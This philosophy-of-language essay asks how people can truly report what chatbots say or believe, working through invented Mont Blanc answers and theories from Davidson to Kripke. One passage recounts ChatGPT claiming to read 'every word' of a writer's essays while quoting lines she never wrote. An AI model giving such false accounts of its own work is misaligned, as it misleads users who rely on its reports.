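# Attributing assertions and beliefs to language models across prompts, languages and versions

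## What does it mean to report what a language model said or believes?

A speech report attributes a statement to someone ("Galileo said that the earth moves"), and a belief report attributes an opinion ("Galileo believes that the earth moves"). Philosophers of language have studied both since Gottlob Frege's work in the 1890s, nearly always with people as the subjects. People now also report what language models such as ChatGPT and Claude say or believe. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a text, and a chatbot is a product built around such a model. A person who gives one answer in English on Monday and the opposite answer in Italian on Tuesday has changed her mind, lied, or misunderstood the question. A model can give both answers in the same second, in two separate conversations, without changing at all.

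Six invented answers illustrate the difficulties. Each comes from a separate conversation with one of two versions of the same imaginary chatbot. The verb used for them is "outputs", which leaves open whether a chatbot says anything at all.

- (A) A user asks in English for the highest mountain in Europe. Version 1 outputs "Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe."
- (B) A user asks whether Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe. Version 1 outputs "Yes."
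- (C) A user asks in Italian about Monte Bianco, which is the Italian name for Mont Blanc. Version 1 outputs an Italian sentence to the effect that it is not the highest mountain in Europe.
- (D) In a conversation about Mont Blanc, a user uploads a photograph of Mount Elbrus. Version 1 outputs "This one is higher."
- (E) A user tells version 1 to speak as an Alpine guide of 1850. Version 1 outputs a little speech to the effect that Mont Blanc has no equal in Europe.
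- (F) A user puts the question from A to version 2. Version 2 outputs "Elbrus, if the Caucasus counts as Europe; otherwise Mont Blanc."

Elbrus stands in the Russian Caucasus and is more than 800 metres higher than Mont Blanc. Whether it is in Europe depends on where the continent's border lies, which geographers disagree about. A and C may therefore conflict as much over the meaning of "Europe" as over the heights of the mountains.

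### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that the model uses the tokens so far to compute how probable each token in the vocabulary is as the next one, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", the most probable token should be "be". The program adds one token to the sequence, feeds the longer sequence back in, and repeats until the answer is complete. The model's weights, which are the numerical strengths of the connections in its network, determine the probabilities. Training adjusts the weights in two stages. Pretraining on internet-scale text produces a program that continues any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Posttraining on sample conversations and human rankings of responses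 makes it answer them reliably. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use.

The network outputs only probabilities, so a further step has to pick a token. Most chatbots do this by sampling, which means picking at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the odds beforehand by raising each probability p to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that, after the question in A, version 1 gives 70 per cent to a token that starts "Mont Blanc" and 30 per cent to one that starts "Elbrus". At a temperature of 1 the odds stay at 70 to 30. At 0.5 they become about 84 to 16, and at 2 about 60 to 40. Near zero, "Mont Blanc" is picked every time. Answer A may therefore be only one of several answers that the same weights could have given to the same question. This makes it risky to infer a model's confidence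 in an answer from how often it gives that answer in repeated trials. Millière and Buckner cite Keeling and Street, who argue that this method fails partly because users can change the temperature.

The probabilities also depend on the context, which is everything the model receives before it produces the next token: earlier messages, images, the part of the answer it has already generated, and usually a system prompt. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places at the start and the user normally does not see. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan 2022) describes an early form of system prompt. BOT, a fictional question-answering system, receives a hidden introduction before each question. The introduction sets up a conversation between a user and "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent" and gives two sample questions with answers. This makes an answer the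 most likely continuation, whereas the model might have continued a bare question in some other way. Posttraining now accounts for much of a model's tendency to answer, but developers still write system prompts, and changing one can change a chatbot's answers without changing any weights. The instruction in E likewise changes the context but not the weights.

Names complicate attribution further because a product name such as "ChatGPT" covers a series of versions, or snapshots, each of which is one fixed set of weights. A company can replace one version with the next overnight without telling anyone who quotes the chatbot. Shanahan complains that people also use "large language model" loosely, for both the bare model and the whole system built around it, including the hidden prompt and the code that manages turn-taking.

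### Words, utterances and propositions

An utterance is a single use of a sentence by a particular speaker in a particular context, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Introduction* to pragmatics. If version 1 outputs the sentence in A to a thousand users, it produces a thousand utterances of one sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006) describes utterances more narrowly as "the intentional acts of speakers at times and places". Under that definition, we would have to decide whether a chatbot has intentions before we could call A an utterance. Defining an utterance as one production of a sentence, by a person or a model, at a time and in a context, leaves that question open.

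A proposition is the thing, true or false, that a sentence expresses in its context. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Galileo could express the proposition that the earth moves with the words "La terra si muove", and an English speaker can express the same proposition in English. Similarly, the Italian sentence in C appears to express the exact denial of what A expresses, assuming that "Monte Bianco" and "Mont Blanc" make the same contribution to a proposition. That assumption looks safe because they name the same mountain, but Frege noticed that it can fail even when two names refer to the same thing. The Babylonians had one name for a bright body in the evening sky and another for a bright body in the morning sky, and did not know that both were Venus. They could therefore believe something about Venus under one name and deny the same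 thing under the other.

One sentence can also express different propositions in different contexts. "This one is higher" can be true beside a photograph of Elbrus and false beside a photograph of Ben Nevis. The words keep their dictionary meanings, but what "this one" refers to depends on the context, and so does what it is being compared with, which only the earlier conversation can supply.

Direct quotation reports the words of an utterance, and an indirect report gives the proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates the difference with a remark by the logician W. V. Quine. One can write that Quine said "Quotation has a certain anomalous feature", or that Quine said that quotation has a certain anomalous feature, but only the first reports his exact words. Replacing a quoted word with a perfect synonym can make a true sentence false. For example,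 "bachelor" has eight letters, but "unmarried man" does not. Similarly, it is false that version 1 produced the words "Mont Blanc is Europe's highest mountain", but the indirect report "version 1 said that Mont Blanc is Europe's highest mountain" is still true because it doesn't depend on the exact wording.

Answers C and E appear above only as indirect reports, and readers probably did not need the exact words. An indirect report is even more clearly better for B, because a quotation would be just "Yes", which is uninformative without the question. Newspapers often combine quotation and paraphrase, and this works well for F. We can report that version 2 said that Elbrus is the highest mountain in Europe "if the Caucasus counts as Europe". It is harder to say how far a paraphrase may differ from the original. That depends on what Donald Davidson called samesaying, the relation between two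 utterances that say the same thing.

### What the report about Mont Blanc leaves open

Suppose someone reports, "The model said that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe." Most philosophers have long accepted that a report of the form "x said that p" is true if and only if x stands in the relation of saying to the proposition that p, a view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Frege and Bertrand Russell. This is written S(x, p), and "x believes that p" is written B(x, p). The analysis explains some obvious inferences. For example, if Galileo and Sara both said that the earth moves, then there is something they both said. Some philosophers doubt that "that the earth moves" names an object, but the scheme is useful even to them because it separates the subject x, the content p and the relation that must hold between them.

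A's content seems the easiest to report, but the reporter still has to decide what "Europe" covers. In B the proposition comes from the user's question, and in D it comes partly from a photograph. F is easy to misreport. It contains the name "Mont Blanc" and answers the question in A, so a hurried reporter could say that a second model puts Mont Blanc first, or that it puts Elbrus first. Both reports would be wrong, because F puts neither mountain first unconditionally. The philosopher Alex Davies argues that a true "said that" report can give only part of what the original utterance expressed. If A had gone on to mention the French border, for example, a report could omit the border and still be true. But omitting an if-clause makes the reported claim stronger than the original.

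The if-clause in F also shows why the content of a sentence does not settle what a speaker is doing with it. Frege pointed out that a person who asserts "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not asserted that it is raining, even though the sentence contains those words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* discusses this point alongside C. S. Peirce's remark that one can affirm, deny, doubt or wish the same proposition. It also cites J. L. Austin's distinction between a locutionary act, which is uttering meaningful words, and an illocutionary act, which is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as warning, asking or asserting. To assert a proposition is to put it forward as true and to be open to challenge if it is false. Actors therefore assert almost none of what they say on stage.

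Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether twelve language models take this difference into account when they judge someone else's words. They used sentences of a kind that goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Both halves could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert the whole, because asserting the first half expresses a belief that the second half denies. The researchers asked each model whether a fictional speaker, Robin, makes sense when she sincerely utters such a sentence. They then asked the same question about a case where Robin reads the first half aloud from a school worksheet and adds the second as her own comment. The worksheet raised the share of "yes" answers by an average of 53 percentage points when the models generated reasoning before they answered, and by 40 points when they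 did not. For an ordinary coherent sentence, the gains were 6 and 15 points respectively.

Answer E resembles the worksheet, since version 1 produces the guide's praise on request. The words express something about Mont Blanc, and in a loose sense the model has "said" it, but it is much less clear that anyone has asserted it. Philosophers dispute whether a model ever asserts anything in its own right, and the experiment cannot settle that question. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned Moore's puzzle as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

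"The model" is vague too. It could mean version 1, the product that both versions belong to, or the conversation in which A occurred. For E, it could also mean the Alpine guide. Which one is meant can affect whether a report is true, because version 2 never produced A. Even naming the version may not be specific enough. Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 5.5 with its reasoning mode off and on. With the mode off, it ranked the test sentences as people do, with coherent sentences first, Moore's sentences next and flat contradictions last. With the mode on, it was the only one of the twelve models to depart from that order. A claim about how "Claude" judges such sentences would be hard to evaluate if it didn't specify the version and mode.

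Saying that a model believes something goes further than saying that it asserted it. When Galileo asserts that the earth moves, he expresses a belief only if he is sincere and understands his own words, and nobody can take either condition for granted with a chatbot. In Shanahan's paper, Alice asks her friend Bob and then the chatbot BOT which country lies south of Rwanda. Both answer "Burundi", and she remarks that both knew it. Shanahan accepts the remark as a figure of speech but denies that it is literally true of BOT. He argues that a bare model registers only which words tend to follow which. The system around it is at least the sort of thing that might have beliefs, but one as simple as BOT cannot check its words against the world.

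He was writing about the systems of 2022, and part of his argument applies less well to later ones. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer that a trained model only predicts tokens because its training rewarded token prediction. Training shapes what a system does but does not fully describe it, and posttraining rewards things other than prediction. Their objection answers a quick argument against attributing beliefs to models, but it does not show that models have beliefs. They also report the worry that a system whose outputs shift from prompt to prompt may have no stable belief-like states to describe. Reports of what a model said and reports of what it believes therefore need different evidence. A transcript of A alone is strong evidence that version 1 said that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe. For the claim that version 1 believes it, C matters just as much as A,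 even though the user who received A never saw C.

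## How does "said that" tie a report to someone's words?

After "said that", replacing a name or description with another for the same thing can make a true report false. In most other sentences, the replacement keeps a true sentence true. If the earth moves, so does the third planet from the sun. But if Galileo said that the earth moves, it does not follow that he said that the third planet from the sun moves, because he could have said the first without thinking about the order of the planets. Davidson (1968), in *On Saying That*, adds that the problem affects more than names. Venus and Mercury are the only "inferior planets", meaning planets that orbit closer to the sun than the earth does, but someone who says that Venus is an inferior planet has not said that Venus is identical with Venus or with Mercury.

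The same problem arises with chatbots. Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in the Alps, but A does not mention the Alps. It doesn't follow from A that version 1 said that the highest mountain in the Alps is the highest mountain in Europe.

Any declarative sentence can come after "Galileo said that", so there are infinitely many such reports, and people understand new ones without learning them one at a time. Davidson concludes that the meaning of a report must depend systematically on the structure of the words after "that". But if "the earth" refers to the earth there, as it usually does, replacing it with any other expression for the earth should not change whether the report is true.

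One possible solution is to treat the words after "that" as if they were in quotation marks. Swapping words inside quotation marks is never guaranteed to keep a sentence true, so the puzzle would disappear. However, the same sounds can mean different things in different languages. In Davidson's example, "Empedokles liebt" means "Empedocles loves" in German but sounds like "Empedocles leaped" in English. A report would therefore also have to specify a language. But if "said that" contained a hidden reference to English, the French "dit que" could not translate it.

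Another possibility is that the report compares two speakers, so that it is true if Galileo uttered a sentence that meant, spoken by him, what "The earth moves" means spoken by the reporter. Davidson thinks this is nearly right, but the reporter only mentions the sentence "The earth moves", as one mentions a word when counting its letters. Because she does not use the sentence, she has not said anything that could match what Galileo said.

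### Davidson's two utterances

Davidson's solution is to have the reporter use the sentence. Suppose Galileo utters "Eppur si muove" and the reporter, speaking for herself, utters "The earth moves". They have said the same thing, so Davidson calls them samesayers. The reporter can state that fact by pointing back at her own words, as in "The earth moves. Some utterance of Galileo's and my last utterance make us samesayers." A shorter version is "The earth moves. Galileo said that." Here "that" is a demonstrative, a word for pointing, as in "I'll have that". Reversing the order gives "Galileo said that. The earth moves", and dropping the first full stop gives the ordinary English report. Davidson notes that, according to the *Oxford English Dictionary*, the "that" in such reports developed from the demonstrative.

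Lepore and Loewer (1989), in *You Can Say That Again*, write the result like this:

(∃u)(U(Galileo, u) & SS(u, that)). [The earth moves.]

The first part means that Galileo produced an utterance which samesays that, where "that" points to the reporter's next utterance, the sentence in square brackets. Only the first part has to be true for the report to be true, so a reporter who thinks that the earth stands still can report Galileo correctly.

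Davidson's account explains why substitution fails. The words "the earth" are not in the part that makes the report true or false. If the reporter replaces them with "the third planet from the sun", she produces a different utterance, and "that" refers to it instead. The truth of the report can therefore change, just as "I painted that" can be true of one picture and false of another. The words after "that" also keep their ordinary meanings. Frege held that inside a report "the earth" stops referring to the earth and refers to a way of thinking about it. Davidson finds this incredible and hopes to recover what he calls our "semantic innocence".

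Davidson's account depends on samesaying. Two utterances samesay each other if they have the same import, which Lepore and Loewer explain as the information that someone who understands an utterance can get from it. If Barbarella utters "I am hungry" and Arabella points at her and utters "She is hungry", the two utterances samesay each other, but if both women utter "I am hungry", their utterances do not. Lepore and Loewer give no strict definition of samesaying and suspect that nobody can, but they assume that people's habits of reporting fix the relation well enough. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) describes samesaying as whatever relation makes the reports come out intuitively right. Davidson's account therefore gives the form of a report but little help in deciding whether a disputed report is correct.

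For A, the formula requires that version 1 produced an utterance that samesays the reporter's own "Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe". A is such an utterance if "Europe" covers the same territory in both. If "Europe" includes the Caucasus in the reporter's utterance but not in version 1's, the two utterances have the same words but do not samesay each other.

B is harder because its content comes from the user's question. Lepore and Loewer let a listener draw on context, and they list the speaker, the time and what the speaker is pointing at. If we add the user's question to that list, B has the same import as A, and the same report is true of both.

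### A relation to a proposition instead

On the older view of Frege and Russell, the report relates Galileo to a proposition, S(Galileo, p). This seems simpler. A and B get the same report because they express the same proposition, and the reporter's own utterance is not part of the analysis.

It is hard to say what a proposition is. Lepore and Loewer argue that each of the usual answers makes some false report true. If a proposition is the set of possible situations in which a sentence is true, then when Galileo said that the earth moves, he also said that the earth moves and that it is either raining or not raining, since adding something that must be true leaves the set unchanged. If it is a combination of Fregean senses, the ways in which words present things, then anyone who says that bachelors are unmarried males has said that bachelors are bachelors. If it is built from the objects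 and properties themselves, then anyone who says that Cicero is Cicero has said that Cicero is Tully, since both names refer to the same Roman. Defenders of these views have tried to explain these results away, but Lepore and Loewer find their explanations unconvincing.

Davidson's objection to propositions is different and comes from Quine. Davidson thinks two reporters can describe the same remark with sentences that differ in meaning and both be right. This would be hard to understand if Galileo had said exactly one proposition.

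### Objections to Davidson

Some critics object that, on Davidson's account, a report that should be only about Galileo also refers to the reporter's English utterance. Galileo could have said that the earth moves even if English had never existed. Lepore and Loewer reply that a report can refer to an English utterance without implying that the utterance exists. The samesaying relation can hold between the reporter's actual words and an utterance of Galileo's in a possible world without English.

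The philosopher Brian Loar raised a related worry about reports of reports. In "Laplace said that Galileo said that the earth moves", the second "that" points to an English utterance to which Laplace never referred. Loar assumes that a reporter can attribute a remark about a thing only to someone who referred to that thing. Lepore and Loewer give a counterexample in which Barbarella points at a Saab 900 and says that she wants a car like that. Arabella can report this correctly while pointing at another Saab 900. This is a good reply, and it also defends a very common kind of report about chatbots, in which a newspaper says that a user said that a chatbot said something.

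A more serious complaint is that Davidson's account makes obviously good arguments invalid. If Galileo said that the earth moves, and the earth does move, then he said something true. But on Davidson's account the first premise is only "Galileo said that", which doesn't mention the earth. Lepore and Loewer concede that the argument is invalid as it stands. It becomes valid if we add the premise that the utterance "that" points to is true if and only if the earth moves. Everyone who understands the reporter's words already knows this, which would explain why nobody notices that a premise is missing.

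Tsohatzidis (2015), in *Truth ascriptions, falsity ascriptions, and the paratactic analysis of indirect discourse*, does not consider the argument incomplete, and holds that a person who could not see that it was valid would not understand what truth is. He also points out that saying two utterances have the same content does not tell you what that content is. Someone may truthfully tell you that a Finnish utterance has the same content as a Turkish one, and you may still not know what either means. Similarly, if a newspaper prints "Version 1 said that" followed by the Italian sentence from C, a reader who knows no Italian can accept the report without learning what version 1 said.

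That reader would not trouble Lepore and Loewer. They give the example of a man who walks in on a physics lecture and reports that the lecturer said he had conducted three tests of Bell's inequalities. The man adds that he has no idea what Bell's inequalities are, but his report is true. Lepore and Loewer are right about such cases. But the argument about Galileo still seems valid as it stands, and the view that "said" relates speakers to propositions explains this more directly. This counts in favour of that view, although it still has trouble with Cicero and Tully.

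Biro (2021), in *What Galileo Said*, argues that Davidson's account has trouble with tense. Suppose a friend calls on Monday and says "I am in Paris". On Tuesday, "He said that he was in Paris" is a correct report. "He said that he is in Paris" is incorrect unless he also said he would be staying. By the same rule, the correct report of what Galileo said in 1633 is that the earth moved. This gives Davidson a dilemma. If the reporter's second utterance is "The earth moves", it is about the reporter's own time. If it is "The earth moved", Galileo would have used those words to mean something different, that the earth had moved before he spoke.

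Biro concludes that samesaying is too strong a requirement for a correct report. This may go too far, because a change of tense can help to preserve import. "It was raining", said on Tuesday, can give the same information about Monday that "It is raining" gave on Monday. But a listener can tell which past time "moved" refers to only by looking back at "said". This counts against Davidson's claim that the two parts of a report are semantically independent. The tense hardly matters in reports about mountains, but if a chatbot names the holder of a record or an office, a present-tense report may attribute to it a claim about a time that the original answer did not cover.

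### When a true report says less than the original

Both views suggest that a reporter reproduces the content of the original, but Cappelen and Lepore (1997) argue in *On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and Theory of Meaning* that reporters often don't. They attack the principle that an utterance has the content that p if and only if "She said that p" is a true report of it. If someone says that he bought a pair of shoes and then ate lunch, we can truly report that he said that he bought a pair of shoes. A journalist can sum up a long speech by President Clinton as "Clinton says he'll cut taxes." If François says that chartreuse is Maria's favourite colour, a reporter whose listeners don't know the word can point at a chartreuse dress and say that, according to François, the colour of that dress is Maria's favourite. This last report involves the same kind of substitution that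 failed for Galileo, so substitution after "said that" is risky but not always wrong.

The principle also fails in the other direction. "Fortnight" and "two weeks" mean the same thing, so "A fortnight is two weeks" arguably has the same content as "Two weeks are two weeks". But if someone asks a pupil what his teacher Benson taught him today, the pupil would be wrong to answer that Benson said that two weeks are two weeks.

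Cappelen and Lepore reject the view that loose reports are false but convenient. They argue that English speakers judge these reports true, and that anyone who overrules those speakers has to explain why we would keep up a practice of spreading falsehoods. They also deny that "literally said" restores the principle, because a person who asks whether someone literally said something is usually asking for the exact words. B shows why we shouldn't infer what words mean from reports of what was said. It may be true that version 1 said that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe, but that is no reason to give the word "Yes" a meaning about mountains.

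A report can be looser than the speaker's words, but not everything that follows from those words is something the speaker said. In *Weak Speech Reports*, Abreu Zavaleta imagines that Anna utters "Bob and Carla passed the exam." Anna said that Carla passed, but she did not say that either Carla passed or pandas are cute, although this also follows from her words. Abreu Zavaleta tests such reports by considering whether Anna could reasonably protest. She could reasonably say, "Wait a moment! I didn't say anything about whether pandas are cute!", but the same protest about whether Carla passed would be absurd. A true report can still mislead. If someone asks whether Bob passed, answering that Anna said that Carla did will suggest that Anna didn't say Bob passed.

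So a true report cannot be just any consequence of what the speaker said. Abreu Zavaleta's explanation is that utterances make possibilities salient as well as giving information. "Cardinals are crimson" raises one possibility, while "Cardinals are crimson or scarlet" raises two. In a true report, two conditions hold:

- each possibility that the speaker raised entails some possibility that the report attributes to her, and
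- each possibility that the report attributes to her follows from one that she raised.

If Anna utters "Cardinals are crimson", she has said that they are red. But she has not said that they are crimson or scarlet, because nothing she said entails that they are scarlet.

This helps us compare A with F. A entails that either Mont Blanc or Elbrus is the highest mountain in Europe, and F seems to entail it too. A reporter who wanted the two versions to agree might claim that both said so. Abreu Zavaleta's second condition rules out that report for A, which does not raise the possibility that Elbrus is the highest. B does not raise it either, if we fill in its content from the user's question.

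The two conditions may still allow too many reports. If neither the original nor the report contains an "or", the conditions require only that the original entail the report. Version 1 would then count as having said that two and two make four by producing A, because every sentence entails it. The account needs a further restriction to exclude this.

Davies's *A (contingent) content-parthood analysis of indirect speech reports* sets a stricter test, requiring that what the report attributes to the speaker be part of what she expressed. Parthood depends on what exactly makes a sentence true or false. Ecuador's laws and politics, but not conditions on Mars, make it true that Quito is the capital of Ecuador. A verifier is a state that makes a sentence true and contains nothing superfluous, and a falsifier is a state that makes it false. Davies counts P as part of Q if every verifier of Q includes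 a verifier of P, every verifier of P belongs to some verifier of Q, and every falsifier of P includes a falsifier of Q. This excludes the pandas, since their cuteness would make the "or" sentence true but is not part of Bob and Carla's passing. It also excludes arithmetic from A.

Abreu Zavaleta considered similar definitions by Kit Fine and Stephen Yablo and rejected them because they seemed to exclude too much. A scarlet cardinal makes it true that cardinals are red, but its being scarlet is not part of any cardinal's being crimson. Under those definitions, "Anna said that cardinals are red" would be false. Davies avoids this by supposing that there is a state of simply being red, which is part of both being scarlet and being crimson. The disagreement is about what makes a general claim true, and the reports alone cannot settle it.

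Davies supports his view with the odd sound of certain conjunctions. "Arun made an omelette and he made something he could eat" suggests that the omelette was inedible, because we expect the second half of an "and" sentence to add something new. Suppose Kadi says that she bought shoes and then ate lunch. It is true that she said that she bought shoes, but it sounds wrong to report that she said that she bought shoes and then ate lunch *and* that she said that she bought shoes, because the second report repeats part of the first. The "and" would be fine if she had said two unrelated things. The same goes for A, from which we can report both that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe and that it is in Europe. These are not two separate claims by version 1, which matters when counting a model's assertions.

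On Davies's account, what counts as part of what someone said can also depend on the facts. If Kadi says that she did not fail any students, we can report that she said that Alice passed, provided that Alice is in her class and that a student whom Kadi does not fail thereby passes. By the same reasoning, if "Europe" in A includes the Caucasus, version 1 said that Mont Blanc is higher than Elbrus, which is plainly false. If "Europe" leaves the Caucasus out, version 1 did not say anything about Elbrus. We cannot tell from the wording of A whether "Europe" includes the Caucasus.

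A different approach gives more weight to the reporter's purpose. Wieland argues in *Indirect Reports and Pragmatics* that a good report conveys whatever about the original was relevant to the reporter and her audience. Suppose a woman says that she had low-fat nachos for lunch. We can usually leave out "low-fat", but if someone asks whether she ate anything healthy, "She said that she had nachos" is a bad report. A report can also serve the reporter's purpose and still be open to objection. If the woman remarks that the room is stuffy, she may well want us to open a window, but she could fairly object that she never said so. Cresswell (2000), in *How Do We Know What Galileo Said?*, likewise concludes that samesaying is a pragmatic notion, not a semantic one.

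Purpose clearly affects which reports are helpful. A hiker who wants a rough answer can report A and B in the same words and ignore the border of Europe, but a researcher checking whether A conflicts with C can't. It's less clear that purpose decides which reports are true. Anna did say that Carla passed, even when that doesn't help answer a question about Bob. The nachos case looks similar, since the woman did say that she had nachos.

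### What the speaker has to contribute

None of these accounts explicitly requires the original speaker to believe what she says. Davidson requires an utterance with the right import. If "said" relates a speaker to a proposition, she must have expressed that proposition in some way that counts as saying it. Abreu Zavaleta requires her to have expressed it, or something suitably stronger, through the meaning of her words. For Davies, she must have uttered one or more sentences whose content, in context, includes what the report attributes to her. A easily meets these last two conditions if its words have their ordinary English meanings. B meets them only if we treat "Yes" as short for a full sentence or let the user's question complete it. For Wieland, much depends on the reporter's judgment of what her audience needs.

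It is also unclear whether the speaker must have asserted anything. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary requires Galileo's utterance to be assertive. Davidson himself says this depends on "how much of assertion we read into saying". Biro notes that samesaying concerns only what he calls, following Austin, the locutionary act, so a reporter can match the sense and reference of a remark without asserting it herself. The question matters little for A, which at least looks like an assertion, but it matters a lot for the Alpine guide in E.

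Intentions may enter Davidson's formula through samesaying, though the formula does not mention them either. In one example, a man announces, "There's a hippopotamus in the refrigerator." When questioned, he adds that it is roundish and wrinkled, costs a dime, and has pleasant juice, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. At some point we should stop reporting that he said that there was a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, because by "hippopotamus" he evidently means something like an orange. Ordinary English does not settle what he said, so we have to work out what he means by his words and what he believes at the same time. Davidson thinks that beyond a certain point nothing decides between attributing unusual meanings to his words and attributing unusual beliefs to him. The best we can do is choose the translation on which he agrees with us most.

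To apply this to A, suppose the user asks where Europe ends, and version 1 outputs that it ends at the eastern border of Poland. A reporter who counts the Caucasus as part of Europe should then specify the smaller area instead of using "Europe" without comment. She can make this correction from the outputs alone, provided they show a pattern of use coherent enough to interpret. She doesn't need evidence that version 1 formed an intention before it produced A. A stricter critic could reply that the man with the oranges has real beliefs and intentions, which our interpretation tries to get right, and that without them A would have no import for a reporter to match. Davidson's account of reports does not answer this critic, because it assumes that the speaker's words mean something.

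B allows a simpler test. Imagine a program that outputs "Yes" to every question. If someone asks it whether Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe, a stranger might report that the program said that it is. Anyone who learned how the program worked would withdraw the report, because the "Yes" has nothing to do with the question. Producing the right word in the right place is therefore not enough, though the example doesn't show that a speaker needs intentions. Version 1 does better than the program if it would have output "No" to the same question about Ben Nevis.

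## What do the words in a model's output refer to?

The accounts of "said that" assume that the original words have a meaning that a reporter can report, but some philosophers deny that the outputs of language models mean anything. If they are right, version 1's outputs have no more meaning than those of the program that outputs "Yes" to every question, and no report of the form "version 1 said that p" is literally true.

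In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that the outputs of language models have no literal meaning. Their premises are that words have a literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and her listeners naturally assume she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, even though her listeners' interpretation would make it true. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat her word refers to. Words like "tall" work similarly.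 Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, is tall for his age but short for a human being, so whether "Malik is quite tall" is true depends on which comparison the speaker intends.

Many words are not ambiguous in these ways, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a more general argument. Marks on paper mean something only because a community has conventions for using them, and communities differ. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but can be about a car in Britain. A speaker therefore has to select one set of conventions. She can do this without thinking about conventions if, for example, her concept of the flying mammal explains why she uttered "bat".

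Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in a language model plays this role. The letters b-a-t go into the model as the same vector, a list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. Training adjusts the model to predict tokens, and the same kind of network can also learn from protein sequences or brain scans. They conclude that any implicit beliefs and intentions the model may have are about tokens, not bats or mountains.

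They agree that outputs are useful. A reader can give an output an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, and should choose the interpretation she can expect to learn the most from. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, the reader should take "bats" to mean the animals. On this view, reporting that version 1 said that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe would be part of the same pretence.

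The claim about vectors holds only for the first step of processing. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that older systems used one vector for "bank" whether the text was about rivers or money. Current models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word by combining the vectors of the words around it, in proportions that depend on what the model has learned, so "bat" soon has different vectors in texts about caves and cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that vectors, like marks on paper, are open to infinitely many interpretations, but the same seems true of patterns of brain activity considered on their own. Something outside the vectors may have to determine what they represent.

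### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Chatbot outputs are meaningful.
- Outputs are meaningful only if their producer has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, for people as well as for chatbots. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third because they consider ChatGPT a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

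Their main evidence is slips of the tongue. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but instead says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She has said something false and loses the point, even if everyone can tell it was a slip. She didn't intend to use the word "rats", but it still had its ordinary meaning. Psychologists explain such slips by supposing that a concept activates several related entries in a speaker's mental dictionary, and that the speaker sometimes produces the wrong one.

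Stone and Stojnić conclude that the word a person utters depends on which entry her mind selects and where that entry came from. For example, "racket" is two words with one spelling. The word for sports equipment goes back through French to Arabic, and the word for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. On this account, Sita's remark was about an animal because her mind selected the entry for the animal, regardless of what she meant to communicate.

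Stone and Stojnić argue that something similar happens in language models. During training, the vectors for "racket" move in one direction when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and in another when the nearby words are "din" and "banging". They cite experiments suggesting that trained models distinguish quite fine shades of meaning. The words in an output also have the right history, because the model learned them from text that people wrote. A can have its English meaning even if Version 1 doesn't take part in the conventions of English, just as we count a chess program's outputs as moves even though the program doesn't intentionally follow the rules of chess.

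Stone and Stojnić make this claim only about a chatbot's sentences. They do not claim that the chatbot itself means what those sentences mean, and they leave open whether it asserts anything.

They also argue that critics of chatbots need outputs to be meaningful. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It produced text saying that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. We can call this output false only if it means something. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that it is false on its most natural interpretation, which is how they themselves describe such errors.

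The slips are harder for them to explain, but they don't show that a system with no intentions at all can produce meaningful words. The contestant is trying to speak English and has something to say about cats, so her slip shows only that a word can have its meaning without an intention to use that word. To support that broader claim, Stone and Stojnić rely on the history of the words. The role of history is clearest with names.

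### How "Mont Blanc" refers to a mountain

According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a name usually begins when someone gives it to a thing in a kind of baptism. Other people learn the name from the first users and pass it on. A speaker at the end of this chain refers to the thing that was first given the name, even if most of what she believes about it is wrong.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models Refer?*, give the example of Lucy, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence says that Peano proved arithmetic is incomplete, but it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. If Lucy repeats the sentence, she says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Her only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, and she couldn't pick out either man in a photograph, but she still refers to Peano because she belongs to a community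 that uses his name for him. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would not refer to anyone.

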